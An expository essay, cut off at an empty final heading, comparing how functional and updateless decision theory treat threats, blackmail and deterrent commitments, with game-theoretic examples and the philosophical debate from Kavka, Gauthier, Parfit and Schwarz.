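# Threats and deterrent commitments in functional and updateless decision theory

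## Choosing a policy that others can predict

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. On the standard view, a choice matters only through what it causes. Functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are two related proposals designed for cases where other people predict what the agent will do and act on the prediction. Both grew largely out of discussions on the online forum LessWrong from 2009 onwards. Their advocates conclude that an agent should never reward a threat and should commit to retaliate where retaliation deters. However, a commitment to retaliate can look like a threat to the agent it is meant to deter.

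A simple hypothetical game illustrates the problem. Ana fishes in a bay, and Ben decides whether to fish there too. If he enters, Ana can share the bay with him or fight him for it.

| What happens | Ana gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ben stays out | 10 | 0 |
| Ben enters and Ana shares | 5 | 5 |
| Ben enters and Ana fights | −2 | −2 |

The numbers represent how much each of them values the outcome overall. If Ana enjoyed revenge or hated breaking her word, the −2 would already include that.

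Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction, which means starting from the last move. Once Ben's boat is in the bay, Ana gets 5 by sharing or −2 by fighting, so she shares. Ben expects this, so he enters and gets 5 instead of staying out and getting 0. Ana also gets 5, but she would have had 10 if Ben had believed that she would fight. So before Ben decides, Ana wants it to be true that she will fight, but she wants to share once he has entered.

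The economist Reinhard Selten gave this structure its best-known form in 1978, in a game about a chain store with branches in twenty towns. A potential competitor in each town decides in turn whether to enter. If the competitor stays out, the store gets 5 and the competitor 1; if the competitor enters, each gets 2 when the store cooperates and 0 when it starts a price war. Ana and Ben's game is like a single town, played once, so Ana has no chance to build a reputation. The store has twenty towns, but backward induction still rules out building a reputation by fighting early. In the twentieth town there are no later competitors to deter, so the store cooperates. A price war in the nineteenth would therefore deter no one, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town. Every competitor enters, the store cooperates each time, and it collects 40. If it had convinced the first seventeen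 competitors that it would fight, and cooperated with the last three, it would have collected 91.

### Commitment and credibility

Ana's plan to fight if Ben enters is a *penalty commitment*, a policy of harming another party if that party acts in a specified way. The term is deliberately neutral because it is disputed whether such a plan is a threat or a deterrent. Ana is the *committer* and Ben is the *target*. Ana's *carrying-out cost* is the 7 points she would lose by fighting instead of sharing.

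A commitment is credible when the target has good reason to think that the committer will act on it. Announcing a commitment is not enough to make it credible. Even if Ana intended to share, she would have just as much motive to shout that she will fight, so Ben learns nothing from the shout about whether she will.

In one Nash equilibrium, Ben stays out because Ana would fight if he entered. Neither can gain by changing plans alone, since Ben would do worse by entering and Ana loses nothing by planning to fight while he stays out. Standard game theory nevertheless rules this equilibrium out by requiring subgame perfection, which means that each player's plan must be the best one available at every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. Ana's plan fails this requirement at the point where Ben has entered.

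The requirement rests on causal decision theory (CDT), which Soares and Fallenstein describe as the modern academic standard. A CDT agent chooses the act with the best expected causal consequences from now on. Once Ben is in the bay, nothing Ana does can cause him to have stayed out, so she shares if she follows CDT.

If Ana wants Ben to believe that she would fight, she needs an external arrangement that lowers her payoff from sharing. Suppose she deposits a bond worth 8 with a neighbour, who will keep it if Ben enters and she shares. Sharing would then leave her with −3, which is worse than the −2 from fighting. Any bond above 7 would also make sharing worse than fighting. Provided Ben sees the bond before he chooses, he stays out and Ana gets it back. A CDT agent would post the bond because doing so causes Ben to stay out, but it would have to think of this before Ben chooses and find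 a neighbour to hold the bond.

### Functional decision theory

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) object to this reliance on commitment devices. They argue that binding oneself takes foresight and planning and can use up resources, and that an agent could get the same benefit by acting as it would have bound itself to act. Their theory is an attempt to specify what acting this way involves.

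An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure, wherever that procedure runs or someone predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two distant calculators that both compute 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, yet nobody would imagine one correctly displaying a different sum while the other stayed the same. They call this relation *subjunctive dependence*, and say that two systems depend subjunctively on a function when both compute it. A good prediction of an agent is related to the agent's choice in a similar way.

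In symbols, the two theories differ in what the agent imagines changing:

CDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E[V | do(Act = a), Obs = x]

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

Here P is the agent's beliefs, G a graph of what depends on what, x the agent's observations, and E[V] the expected value of the outcome. The *do* operator, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets one variable directly and recalculates only the variables that depend on it. A CDT agent sets its physical act, so a prediction made yesterday stays the same. An FDT agent sets a variable that represents the output of its own procedure, and the prediction changes too because it depends on that variable. The agent takes x as given in the first formula, but in the second x only determines which of the procedure's outputs the agent is setting, so the agent can still consider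 whether a different output would have led it to see something else.

Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Derek Parfit, illustrates the difference. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift to the city if the agent will withdraw $1,000 on arrival and give it to her. She cannot force the agent to pay, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, being left in the desert would be as bad as losing $1,000,000.

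Once in the city, a CDT agent compares paying $1,000 with paying nothing and keeps the money. If it can foresee this in the desert, it cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver very probably leaves without the agent.

A *policy* is a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation it might face. If the driver is 99% accurate about payers and non-payers alike, a policy of paying loses $10,990 on average, because the agent pays the fare in 99 cases out of 100 and is abandoned in the other. A policy of not paying loses $990,000 on average. An FDT agent pays even after it has reached the city, because when it imagines its procedure returning "keep the money", it also imagines a driver who predicted that. At these stakes, paying is the better policy once the driver's accuracy passes about 50.03%, so the argument doesn't need a near-perfect predictor.

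Many philosophers are not persuaded by this. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz attributes the disagreement to the standard by which choices are judged. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agents who have it, while Schwarz holds that a choice can be irrational even when most of the people who make it end up richer. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictors in their examples respond only to what an agent will do, not to how it decides, so any agent can collect the reward by predictably taking the rewarded action. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a third reading, which keeps the recommendations but drops the claim that they amount to a rival decision theory. On this reading, an agent that pays the driver is cooperating with its past self.

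If Ana followed CDT and saw the game coming, she would also want to be someone who predictably fights, which is why she would post the bond. The two sides disagree only about whether fighting would be rational if she had posted no bond and found Ben in the bay anyway.

### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) had already approached the problem in terms of programs, before the name "updateless" was in use. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm S, which receives its memories and sensory data as an input X and must return an output Y. S works out what would logically follow from its returning Y on input X, in every program that contains S or an equivalent algorithm. Dai treats the physical universe as one such program. S then returns the output with the highest expected utility. It never revises its probabilities based on X, whereas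 an ordinary Bayesian reasoner would.

In Dai's worked example, counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads, so the agent knows it cannot get the $10,000, and most people's instinct is to keep the $100. The UDT agent pays, because the policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average when judged from before the toss, assuming a perfect predictor. Similarly, if Ana fights after Ben has entered, she loses 7 points for the sake of an outcome that she can see did not happen.

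Dai's first version had the agent choose its response to each observation separately, a flaw he later fixed. The LessWrong reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates the flaw with another coin. The agent sees how the coin landed and asks for either $10 or $20, but it gets nothing unless it would have asked for the same amount had the coin landed the other way. Under the first version, the agent may ask for $10 because it expects that it would have asked for $10 in the other case. Under the later version, it chooses both answers together and always asks for $20.

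The corrected version, UDT 1.1, therefore chooses a whole policy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy f as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where the sum runs over the possible histories E, M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the agent adopts f, and U(E) is the value of that history. The agent finds the best f before any input arrives. When an input does arrive, it does whatever that f prescribes.

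FDT and UDT differ in two ways. Yudkowsky and Soares's published formula for FDT selects an act for the current observation, while UDT 1.1 selects a policy. This difference is smaller than it looks, because they say in a footnote that their preferred version also ranges over policies, and that this matters in some problems with several agents. The second difference, which is harder to resolve, is in how to model one's own procedure returning a different output. FDT does this by surgery on a graph. According to a remark by Soares on the LessWrong page, Dai prefers ordinary conditioning, as in evidential decision theory, using probabilities that also cover mathematical facts the agent has not yet worked out.

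FDT and UDT are both unfinished. Yudkowsky and Soares say that discovering subjunctive dependencies from observation is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, and UDT still lacks a full theory of uncertainty about mathematics. *Logical decision theory* (LDT) is the family name for FDT, UDT and their relatives. The differences between these theories don't affect what Ana should do if Ben simply predicts her policy and responds to it.

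### When the target is an agent too

AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, reduces UDT to choosing the strategy with the greatest expected utility, without first conditioning on where in the game the agent is. AlephNeil acknowledges that this rule is for a single decision-maker. It treats other players only as "robots" whose behaviour the agent tries to infer from their source code, and it does not explain what happens when they have their own goals and are reasoning about the agent too.

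If Ben were a robot of that kind, Ana's problem would be easy. He would inspect her policy and make his best reply, so a policy of fighting would bring her 10 and a policy of sharing would bring her 5. Even if he entered with probability q despite her policy, fighting would bring her 10 − 12q on average, which is more than the 5 from sharing as long as q is below 5/12, or about 42%. The LessWrong page makes the same argument about a woman who vows to hunt down anyone who steals from her. The vow is worth having because she seldom has to carry it out. In effect, UDT drops the requirement of subgame perfection, which restores the equilibrium in which Ben stays out.

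But Ben may be choosing a policy too, with Ana as the one who predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares's agent refuses to pay a blackmailer even after receiving the letter, and Ben could respond to penalties the same way and enter regardless. Whether he should seems to depend on what he thinks Ana is doing. She may be protecting a living she already had, or she may be claiming the whole of a bay that would feed them both and be prepared to hurt herself to get it. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so they don't determine whether Ana's announcement that she will fight if Ben enters is a threat or a deterrent.

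## Why the same reasoning refuses threats and makes deterrent commitments

Yudkowsky and Soares use a story they call mechanical blackmail to argue for refusing threats. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and the agent. She has written a program that, if started, will publish it online, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. It stops only if the agent pays her $1,000 within 24 hours. She wants the $1,000 but doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts, with perfect accuracy, that the agent would pay. When the program starts, it sends the agent a letter, and the agent has just received one.

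A CDT agent pays because the program is already running, so paying loses $1,000 and refusing loses $1,000,000. The blackmailer started the program because she foresaw this reasoning. Before the program started, the same agent would have paid for a device that bound it to refuse, because the blackmailer would then have left it alone.

### The argument for refusing

An FDT agent refuses without needing the device. The argument has three premises:

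1. Before she commits herself, the committer predicts how the target would respond.
2. She commits only if she predicts that the target would yield.
3. Her prediction depends on the target's policy, so a different policy would have led her to predict something else.

Refusing is the better policy because a target who would pay gets the letter and loses $1,000, while one who would refuse never gets the letter and loses nothing.

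The FDT agent still reaches this conclusion after receiving the letter, for the same reason that it pays the driver after reaching the city. When it imagines its procedure returning "refuse", the letter almost certainly never came. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the agent would not want to switch to CDT just this once, since an algorithm that made such exceptions would be a tempting target.

If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, a refuser never actually holds the letter, and refusing seems to cost nothing. The cost appears once she can make mistakes. Suppose that someone who would pay always gets the letter, and that someone who would refuse gets it by mistake with probability e. If the harm is H and the demand is d, refusing is the better policy when

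e × H < d

Yudkowsky and Soares set e at 0.0009. A refuser then loses $900 on average and a payer loses $1,000, so the FDT agent refuses. It does so even when it holds the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake, which means that it knowingly loses $1,000,000. With these stakes, it would pay if the error rate were above 0.1%. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as a rate at which it would pay. This is presumably a slip for 0.11%, since at 0.011% a refuser would lose only $110 on average.)

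The argument depends mostly on the second premise. If the blackmailer started the program regardless of what she predicted, refusing would prevent nothing, and an FDT agent would pay like anyone else. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) makes a similar point about nature, saying that a farmer should not turn down a field that yields an unfairly small amount of grain. The field isn't predicting the farmer, so turning the grain down would not make it yield more. These theories therefore reach "never reward a threat" by calculation, when the people who make threats choose their targets by predicting who will give in, rather than assuming it as a basic principle.

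### Blackmail in both directions

Ana's problem in the bay has the same structure as the blackmailed agent's. Ben predicts what she would do and enters only if he expects her to share, so fighting is the better policy for her. Her deterrent commitment is therefore a policy of refusal, and Ben's entry corresponds to the blackmailer's letter.

But Ben can reason the same way. Suppose Ana predicts his policy before deciding whether to commit to fighting. She will commit only if she expects him to stay out, because if he enters anyway, she gets −2 instead of 5. If Ben's policy is to stay out whenever she has committed, she commits and he gets 0. If his policy is to enter regardless, she shares and he gets 5. So his best policy is to enter regardless.

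The table sets the three cases side by side. The payoffs are those of the party deciding whether to yield.

| | Mechanical blackmail | The bay, if Ben predicts Ana | The bay, if Ana predicts Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must decide whether to yield | The agent | Ana | Ben |
| What the predictor does if it expects the other to yield | Starts the program | Enters | Commits to fighting |
| Payoff from a policy of yielding | −$1,000 | 5 | 0 |
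| Payoff from a policy of refusing, if the predictor foresees it | $0 | 10 | 5 |
| Payoff from refusing after the predictor has gone ahead anyway | −$1,000,000 | −2 | −2 |

In every column a foreseen refusal is the best outcome, yielding is second and an unforeseen refusal is the worst. The calculation is also the same each time. The agent chooses the policy π that maximises

U(π, r(π))

where r(π) is the other party's best reply to π and U is the agent's own payoff. This formula takes in what each outcome is worth and who responds to whom. It has no term for who was in the bay first, who made the first demand or who would be harming whom. If Ana and Ben give different answers to the question of who is making the threat, they can both do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree.

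The two columns for the bay assume different things about who predicts whom, so Ana and Ben can't both be right about that in the simplest version of the game. If they predict each other, neither column fully describes the situation. If each still acts on the column that suits them, Ben enters, Ana fights and both get −2.

### Demanding nine dollars out of ten

The ultimatum game shows more clearly how much an agent can claim by this reasoning. An experimenter provides $10. One player, the proposer, offers a split in whole dollars, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. They play only once.

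Once the offer is made, a CDT responder accepts $1 because rejecting it would leave the responder with nothing. A proposer who knows this offers $1 and keeps $9. An updateless responder seems to be resisting exploitation when it rejects such an offer. If the proposer can foresee the rejection, they will offer more.

However, nothing in the reasoning makes the responder stop at an equal split. Yudkowsky describes an updateless responder facing a CDT proposer that can simulate it. The responder finds no policy that would bring it $10, but finds that it can get $9 by rejecting every smaller offer. The proposer simulates each offer from $1 to $9 and learns that the responder will accept only $9. Since keeping $1 is better than nothing, the proposer offers $9.

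The same rule leads the responder to reject both $1 and $8. Rejecting $1 looks like a refusal to be exploited, while rejecting $8 looks like extortion, because the responder is prepared to destroy the $10 unless it gets nearly all of it. An LDT proposer facing a CDT responder does equally well, because it can offer $1 and count on the responder to accept. The split in these examples depends on which player adapts to the other's policy.

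Yudkowsky does not recommend demanding $9 from everyone. He writes that between two LDT agents, the situation seems at first to turn into "precommitment warfare", and he knows of no formal solution. He informally suggests that the responder accept unfair offers with some probability, but this requires a standard of fairness that the maximising rule does not supply.

In *Review: Planecrash*, a review of Yudkowsky's novel-length work of fiction, L Rudolf L notes that Yudkowsky endorses both ignoring threats, so that nobody has a reason to make them, and making deterrence commitments that maintain good equilibria. L Rudolf L objects that "your deterrence commitment could be interpreted as a threat by someone else". In the bay, this happens even though both parties understand the payoffs.

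### The earlier debate about deterrence

Philosophers debated such commitments well before FDT and UDT. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, considers a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only if it intends to retaliate, since its rival would probably discover a bluff through leaks or espionage. If the attack came, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people. Kavka argues that it can still be right to form the intention, because it would very likely prevent a terrible injustice and the harm threatened is at most roughly equal to the harm prevented.

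This conflicts with the plausible principle that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. Kavka thinks the principle fails here because deterrent intentions are "self-stultifying", meaning that if such an intention works, the occasion for acting on it never arises. The intention's good effects come from other people's responses to it, not from the act. Advocates of FDT rely on the same feature when they judge Ana's policy by its effect on Ben's decision.

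However, Kavka argues that a good and rational person cannot simply adopt the intention to retaliate, because they see conclusive reasons against retaliating. They can pledge to retaliate, but in his view the pledge would not give them a rational intention, which has to rest on their reasons for the act itself. To form that intention, they would have to become less moral or less rational.

Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, removes the enemy and the moral question. A wealthy donor will pay someone a million dollars at midnight if he believes then that the person intends to drink a toxin the next morning. The donor is very good at detecting intentions, and the toxin causes a day of misery but no lasting harm. The payment doesn't depend on whether the person actually drinks it, so in the morning drinking would bring only the illness. Kavka concludes that a rational person would not drink,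 would know this in advance, and so could not form the intention that earns the money.

The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed, and in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984) he defended carrying out a deterrent threat after it has failed, provided that making it was rational. On this view, an agent deciding whether to retaliate considers whether making the threat was the best choice given what the agent knew at the time, and retaliates if it was. Ana would fight for this reason, and her reasoning would be close to a UDT agent's.

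Ten years later, Gauthier (1994) withdrew this defence in *Assure and Threaten*. He still thought the person in the toxin puzzle should drink, but he now saw an important difference between assurances and threats.

Gauthier's example of an assurance involves two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. The first needs help now and can get it only by sincerely assuring the second that he will help in return. By the time the second farmer's crops are ready, the first has nothing more to gain, because he is about to sell up and move to Florida. Gauthier argues that the first farmer should help anyway, because even after helping he is better off than if he had given no assurance and harvested alone.

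In the example of a threat, two farmers maintain a lane together. One plans to stop contributing, expecting the other to maintain it alone because he needs it. The second farmer threatens to let the lane fall into disrepair. If the threat fails and he carries it out, he is worse off than if he had never made it, because without the threat he would have maintained the lane alone and still had the use of it. Gauthier concludes that the second farmer can't rationally carry out the threat. As a rational agent who knows this, the farmer can't sincerely make it either.

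Gauthier's test can be applied to the cases above by comparing the result of keeping a commitment with the result of never having made it:

- *Parfit's hitchhiker.* An agent that pays the driver loses $1,000, but without the commitment it would have stayed in the desert. It should pay.
- *Ana.* If she fights after Ben has entered, she gets −2, but without the commitment she would have shared and got 5. She should not fight.
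- *Mechanical blackmail.* If the agent has committed to refusing and gets the letter anyway, refusing costs it $1,000,000. Without the commitment it would have paid $1,000. It should pay.

FDT and UDT agents don't make this distinction. If the predictions are accurate enough, they pay the driver, fight Ben and refuse the blackmailer, all for the same reason. The disagreement is about whether an agent should consider what has happened since it made the commitment. Gauthier says that when a threat fails, the agent learns that making it was a mistake, and that it would be irrational to ignore this. When the time comes to honour an assurance, the agent has learned only that the assurance worked. An updateless agent deliberately ignores such information when it evaluates its policy.

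Gauthier's line does not separate threats from deterrents, though. He calls deterrence "a form of threat behavior", and the farmer in his main example of a threat is trying to stop a neighbour from taking advantage of him. The line also puts Ana's commitment to fight and the agent's commitment to refuse on the same side. So it does not support the pair of lessons that advocates of FDT want, which are to refuse threats and to make deterrent commitments.

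Gauthier still allows some threats as parts of a wider policy. A firm may adopt a policy of retaliating against competitors who cut prices. Even if one act of retaliation loses more than it gains, the firm can be better off than if it had never had the policy. If Ana faced a series of rivals, she would gain 5 from each one she deterred and lose 7 in each fight, so deterring two would more than make up for fighting one. Gauthier rules out threats so destructive that carrying one out would outweigh all the benefits of the policy. He also suggests, without settling the question, that threats might prove altogether irrational among fully rational people, since the rational response to a threatener may be "a policy of threat resistance", which is Ben's case for entering regardless.

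Two later replies reject Gauthier's position for opposite reasons. Parfit (2001) notes that it could be in our interests to be disposed both to carry out our own threats and to ignore other people's. It might even be rational to give ourselves these dispositions, but in Parfit's view it could still be irrational to act on them. This objection applies equally to Ana's fighting and Ben's defiance. MacIntosh (2013) argues that the correct theory would count both assurances and threats as rational, and that neither version of Gauthier's theory justifies either.

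### Accepting ruin to save a dollar

Schwarz raises a similar objection to FDT in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In the example, someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin them if it became public, and a blackmailer demands a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good, but not infallible, at predicting how people respond. The victim is certain never to be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not discourage anyone else. Schwarz thinks it obvious that the victim should pay. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse are unlikely to be blackmailed, but Schwarz objects that this victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

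The reply is that the agent is choosing a policy, which also determines what happens in the much more common cases where the blackmailer predicts correctly. By the inequality given earlier, if ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing to pay $1 is the better policy only when the blackmailer misjudges fewer than one refuser in a million. At that error rate, the blackmailer leaves almost everyone who would refuse alone. At higher error rates, an FDT agent would pay the dollar.

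This makes the recommendation less reckless than it first sounds, but it also means the policy saves at most $1 on average. The rare victim who gets the letter has to accept ruin to follow it. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that such conclusions are odd, but they think the conclusions seem less odd if one judges a decision by everything that depends on it, including other people's predictions. Schwarz admits that he can't prove them wrong from premises both sides accept.

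Schwarz also questions their claim that FDT agents do better. Among people who already have the letter, those who follow CDT do far better, because they pay and escape ruin. FDT agents do better only if the comparison includes how often each kind of agent gets a letter. Schwarz agrees that this can be worth including, for instance when an engineer is designing an agent to do well over its whole lifetime.

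The same objection applies to Ana's commitment. Once Ben is in the bay, she can no longer choose an outcome in which he stays out, and she loses 7 by fighting. Anyone who accepts Schwarz's argument about the blackmail victim should therefore also want Ana to share. Answering that argument by appealing to the value of the policy gives Ana a reason to fight, but it also gives Ben the same kind of reason to enter.

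Schwarz suggests that we could also make an agent resist blackmail by keeping CDT and changing what the agent cares about. If the victim is proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to submission, refusing has better consequences, and blackmailers who know this will stay away. The same would be true of Ana if she hated giving way so much that sharing the bay was worth less to her than −2. But pride could equally make Ben enter. A proud agent resists whatever it regards as an insult, so its preferences would have to distinguish threats from deterrents.

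### Treating the theories as advice about commitments

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, Schmied tries to avoid the argument over whether refusing to pay is rational once the threat has been made. Schmied's example is a blackmailer who demands $100, predicts the victim's response almost perfectly and loses a little by making the threat. Everyone in the debate can agree that, before any threat, it would be good to bind oneself not to pay. Binding oneself in advance would also be good in many other situations, but preparing for each one separately would be tedious. Schmied therefore proposes a single "great commitment", made as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand.

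Someone who has made this commitment acts as an FDT agent would, but need not believe that refusing is rational at the time or that they can influence a past prediction. Schmied describes the change as psychological, in that breaking the commitment comes to feel wrong. On this account, decision theory studies which choices are rational, while commitment theory studies how people should bind their future selves to choices that may not be rational.

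The proposal answers part of Schwarz's objection, because a defender no longer has to call it rational to accept ruin rather than pay a dollar. But it still requires the victim to accept ruin. Schmied concedes that whether people could keep such a commitment when their lives were at stake is an empirical question, and prefers the original way of understanding the theories.

Ana and Ben could both make the great commitment years before they meet. Hers would cover fighting and his would cover entering regardless, because each would have wanted to bind themselves to that action if the other was going to predict them. Schmied does not settle exactly which situations the commitment covers or how far it extends in each, and regards working this out as the main task of commitment theory.

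## First test: would the act be carried out anyway?

If Ana would fight Ben even with no hope of influencing him, it seems odd to say that she is threatening him. She would only be telling him what is going to happen. Under the first proposed test, a penalty commitment is therefore a threat if the committer would not inflict the penalty if it had no effect on the target's choice. If the committer would inflict it anyway, announcing it is a *warning*.

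The test fits the argument for refusing blackmail, because that argument does not apply to a committer who would carry out the act whatever the target did. An FDT agent therefore has a reason to refuse threats and heed warnings, without having to judge whether either is fair.

The philosophy paper *Is that a threat?* sorts threats into conditional, categorical and covert ones. Penalty commitments are conditional because they specify what the target would have to do to incur the penalty. Philip Straffin's textbook *Game Theory and Strategy* gives the standard game-theoretic definition of a conditional threat. Alice threatens Bob when she says that if he does X, she will do Y, where Y leaves both of them worse off than if she didn't do Y. Bob then has a reason to avoid X, but he also has a reason to doubt that Alice would follow through, since doing Y would hurt her too.

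If Y would hurt Bob but benefit Alice, she can't threaten him with it, because he already expects her to do it. She can still make a promise, which in this terminology means committing to do something that helps Bob but leaves her worse off. Here, she would promise not to do Y if he does what she wants.

Ana's announcement fits the definition of a threat. Once Ben has entered, Ana gets −2 if she fights and 5 if she shares, and fighting also lowers Ben's payoff by 7. If fighting instead gave her 6, perhaps because she could seize and sell his nets, she would fight whether or not she had announced it, and her announcement would be a warning.

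To see how the difference affects Ben, suppose Ana knew that no message from her could reach him. If fighting is worth 6 to her, he would enter without knowing this, she would fight, and he would get −2. A warning that keeps him out therefore saves him 2 points. In the original game, Ana would have no reason to commit to fighting, because Ben couldn't learn of the commitment. He would enter, she would share, and he would get 5. If her message can reach him and he gives in, he gets 0, which leaves him 5 points worse off.

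### What to compare the penalty with

The word "anyway" can be read in more than one way. The textbook definition compares inflicting the penalty with letting the matter go once the target has acted. Gauthier compares inflicting it with never having committed. On this no-commitment version, the committer is making a threat if carrying out the penalty would leave them worse off than if they had made no commitment.

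In the original game, both versions give the same answer. They can disagree when the commitment has already changed the committer's situation. The table shows Ana's payoff in each of four cases, assuming Ben has entered.

| | Ana fights | Ana lets it go | Ana had never committed | Letting-go version | No-commitment version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original game | −2 | 5 | 5 | Threat | Threat |
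| Fighting is worth 6 to her | 6 | 5 | 6 | Warning | Warning |
| She has posted a bond of 8 | −2 | −3 | 5 | Warning | Threat |
| She has already deterred two rivals, and Ben is the last | 18 | 25 | 15 | Threat | Warning |

The bond is a problem for the letting-go version. Once the neighbour holds the bond, Ana prefers fighting to sharing, so on this version she is only warning Ben. But she posted the bond to keep him out, and he is no better off than if she had bound herself to fight. The no-commitment version gives a more plausible answer, because she would have had 5 if she had never posted the bond.

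In the last row, which gives totals for all three rivals, Ana is in the position of Gauthier's firm. On the no-commitment version, fighting Ben is therefore not a threat, even though it leaves her 7 worse off and there are no more rivals to deter. The more people someone has already intimidated, the more easily their later penalties would avoid counting as threats. To prevent this, a defender of this version would have to leave out the gains from earlier intimidation and compare −2 with 5 again.

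### Deterrents that need a commitment

The test counts any deterrent that needs a commitment as a threat, which is a problem for anyone who wants to refuse threats and also make deterrent commitments. Ana needs a commitment to fight only if she would otherwise prefer to share once Ben had entered, and that preference makes her commitment a threat. If she would prefer to fight anyway, she needs at most to announce it, and her announcement passes the test.

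The no-commitment version leads to the same result in a single encounter if Ben would have entered anyway. Without a commitment, Ana would have fought or shared, whichever she preferred, so fighting can be at least as good for her as that choice only if she would have chosen to fight anyway.

By this test, a commitment to refuse, such as "I will ignore all threats", is also a threat. A responder who turns down $1 in the ultimatum game gives up the dollar and costs the proposer $9. Refusing the mechanical blackmailer after her program has started leaves both parties far worse off than paying would. If Ana has committed to fighting and Ben enters anyway, he loses 2 points and she loses 12, compared with his staying out. Each refusal harms both parties and makes sense only because of its effect on what the other party chooses to do.

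The definition depends only on who loses by the act and why someone would do it. It therefore doesn't exempt Ben for only refusing to let Ana influence him, though that would be a fair distinction in everyday speech. Anyone who wants to condemn blackmail and approve of refusing it needs another way to tell them apart.

Yudkowsky's *Planecrash* imagines a civilisation, dath ilan, that accepts much of this and whose people know a great deal of decision theory. Its government imposes only penalties that it would still have an incentive to impose after someone had broken the law. Its founders thought it dangerous to build a society on penalties that would stop working if people became more rational. The dath ilani still turn down unfair offers even when accepting would leave them better off, but they justify this by appealing to fairness.

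### Mortgages, prices and robbery

Someone who makes it a rule to ignore every threat might stop paying their mortgage when the bank warns that it will repossess the house. The usual reply is that the bank is not making a threat, because it would rather have the house than leave it with a borrower who doesn't pay. A landlord who evicts one tenant to make room for another who will pay is in a similar position.

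These replies depend on the state of the market. Suppose that in a slump the landlord can't find another tenant, and an empty flat costs more to look after than an occupied one. The landlord then gains nothing from an eviction except its effect on how tenants behave. A letter warning of eviction would now be a threat, even if it had the same wording as one sent in better times.

The mortgage is also a problem for the no-commitment version. Suppose the bank lent $200,000 and could sell the house for $150,000. Repossessing the house leaves the bank $150,000 better off than not repossessing it. But if the bank had never made the loan, it would still have its $200,000. The bank's result on the test depends on whether "no commitment" means no loan, or the same loan without any announcement about repossession. Either choice introduces a baseline, an outcome against which to judge whether someone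 has become worse off.

A company might tell its supplier that it will buy elsewhere unless the price falls by 5% within a month. If the company has found another seller at the lower price, the supplier should be glad to know. But if the company has nowhere else to go and would lose money by leaving, it is making a threat. A shopper who spends $6 on time and petrol to save $5 at a distant shop is also penalising the nearer shop at a loss, unless they have some other reason to go. The trip could still make sense as a way to push down the nearer shop's prices. But if those prices only cover the real cost of being nearby, the shopper might drive the shop out of business and have to make the longer trip every time.

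The test doesn't consider whether an act is wrong, so it can classify serious crimes as warnings. Suppose bandits demand half of a village's harvest and say that they will otherwise kill the farmers and take all of it. If the bandits would be happy to do this, their demand is a warning rather than a threat in the technical sense, and the farmers should pay if they have good reason to think that the bandits will then leave. If the bandits would rather go away than fight, the same demand is a threat. Bandits with this preference have a strong incentive to hide it, so the farmers may find it hard to tell which case they are in.

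A burglar with a gun demands a householder's belongings. If a shot would bring the neighbours and the police, she would prefer to leave if he refuses, so she is making a threat. If shooting him would help her escape, she is giving a warning. But then she might also have a reason to shoot him after he hands over his belongings, so she needs to make a believable promise not to. He might believe it if he knows that the police would investigate a murder much more thoroughly than a burglary.

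### Punishment and nuclear retaliation

A state that confines killers protects everyone else, so it would have a reason to confine them even if the prospect of confinement deterred nobody. But a state that crucifies tax evaders has to pay for the executions and loses people who might have paid tax later, so it gains only if fear makes others pay.

Most punishments fall between these cases. Suppose a court gives a robber fifteen years in prison when ten would stop them from robbing anyone else. If the last five years serve only to deter, they are a threat, while the first ten are a warning. A fine for tax evasion passes the test if the state collects more from it than it spends on enforcement.

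Nuclear retaliation is harder to defend on these grounds. Once an attack has come, the nation in Kavka's example can't prevent it by killing people on the other side. It might still gain by destroying missiles that its rival hasn't fired yet, and a commitment to do that could pass the test. But a commitment to destroy the rival's cities would fail if its only purpose was to deter the first attack.

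This is a problem for defenders of LDT who hold two views that seem reasonable separately. One is that sufficiently smart agents would ignore punishment meant only to deter. The other is that a nuclear power should make it very clear that it will retaliate against a nuclear strike in kind. If a smart citizen should ignore a prison sentence that exists only to deter, a smart government should apparently ignore nuclear retaliation that exists for the same reason.

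The two views are consistent if they apply to different kinds of agents. Real governments may respond to fear in ways that ideal agents would not, so a policy of retaliation could work on them. On this account, though, retaliation is still a threat, useful against governments that give in to threats. Two ideal LDT governments would also have no nuclear deterrent against each other, unless some other test allows one. A defender could say that the initial attack is unfair and that retaliation protects a fair outcome, but that is a different argument from saying that the retaliation would happen anyway.

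### Penalties meant for other people

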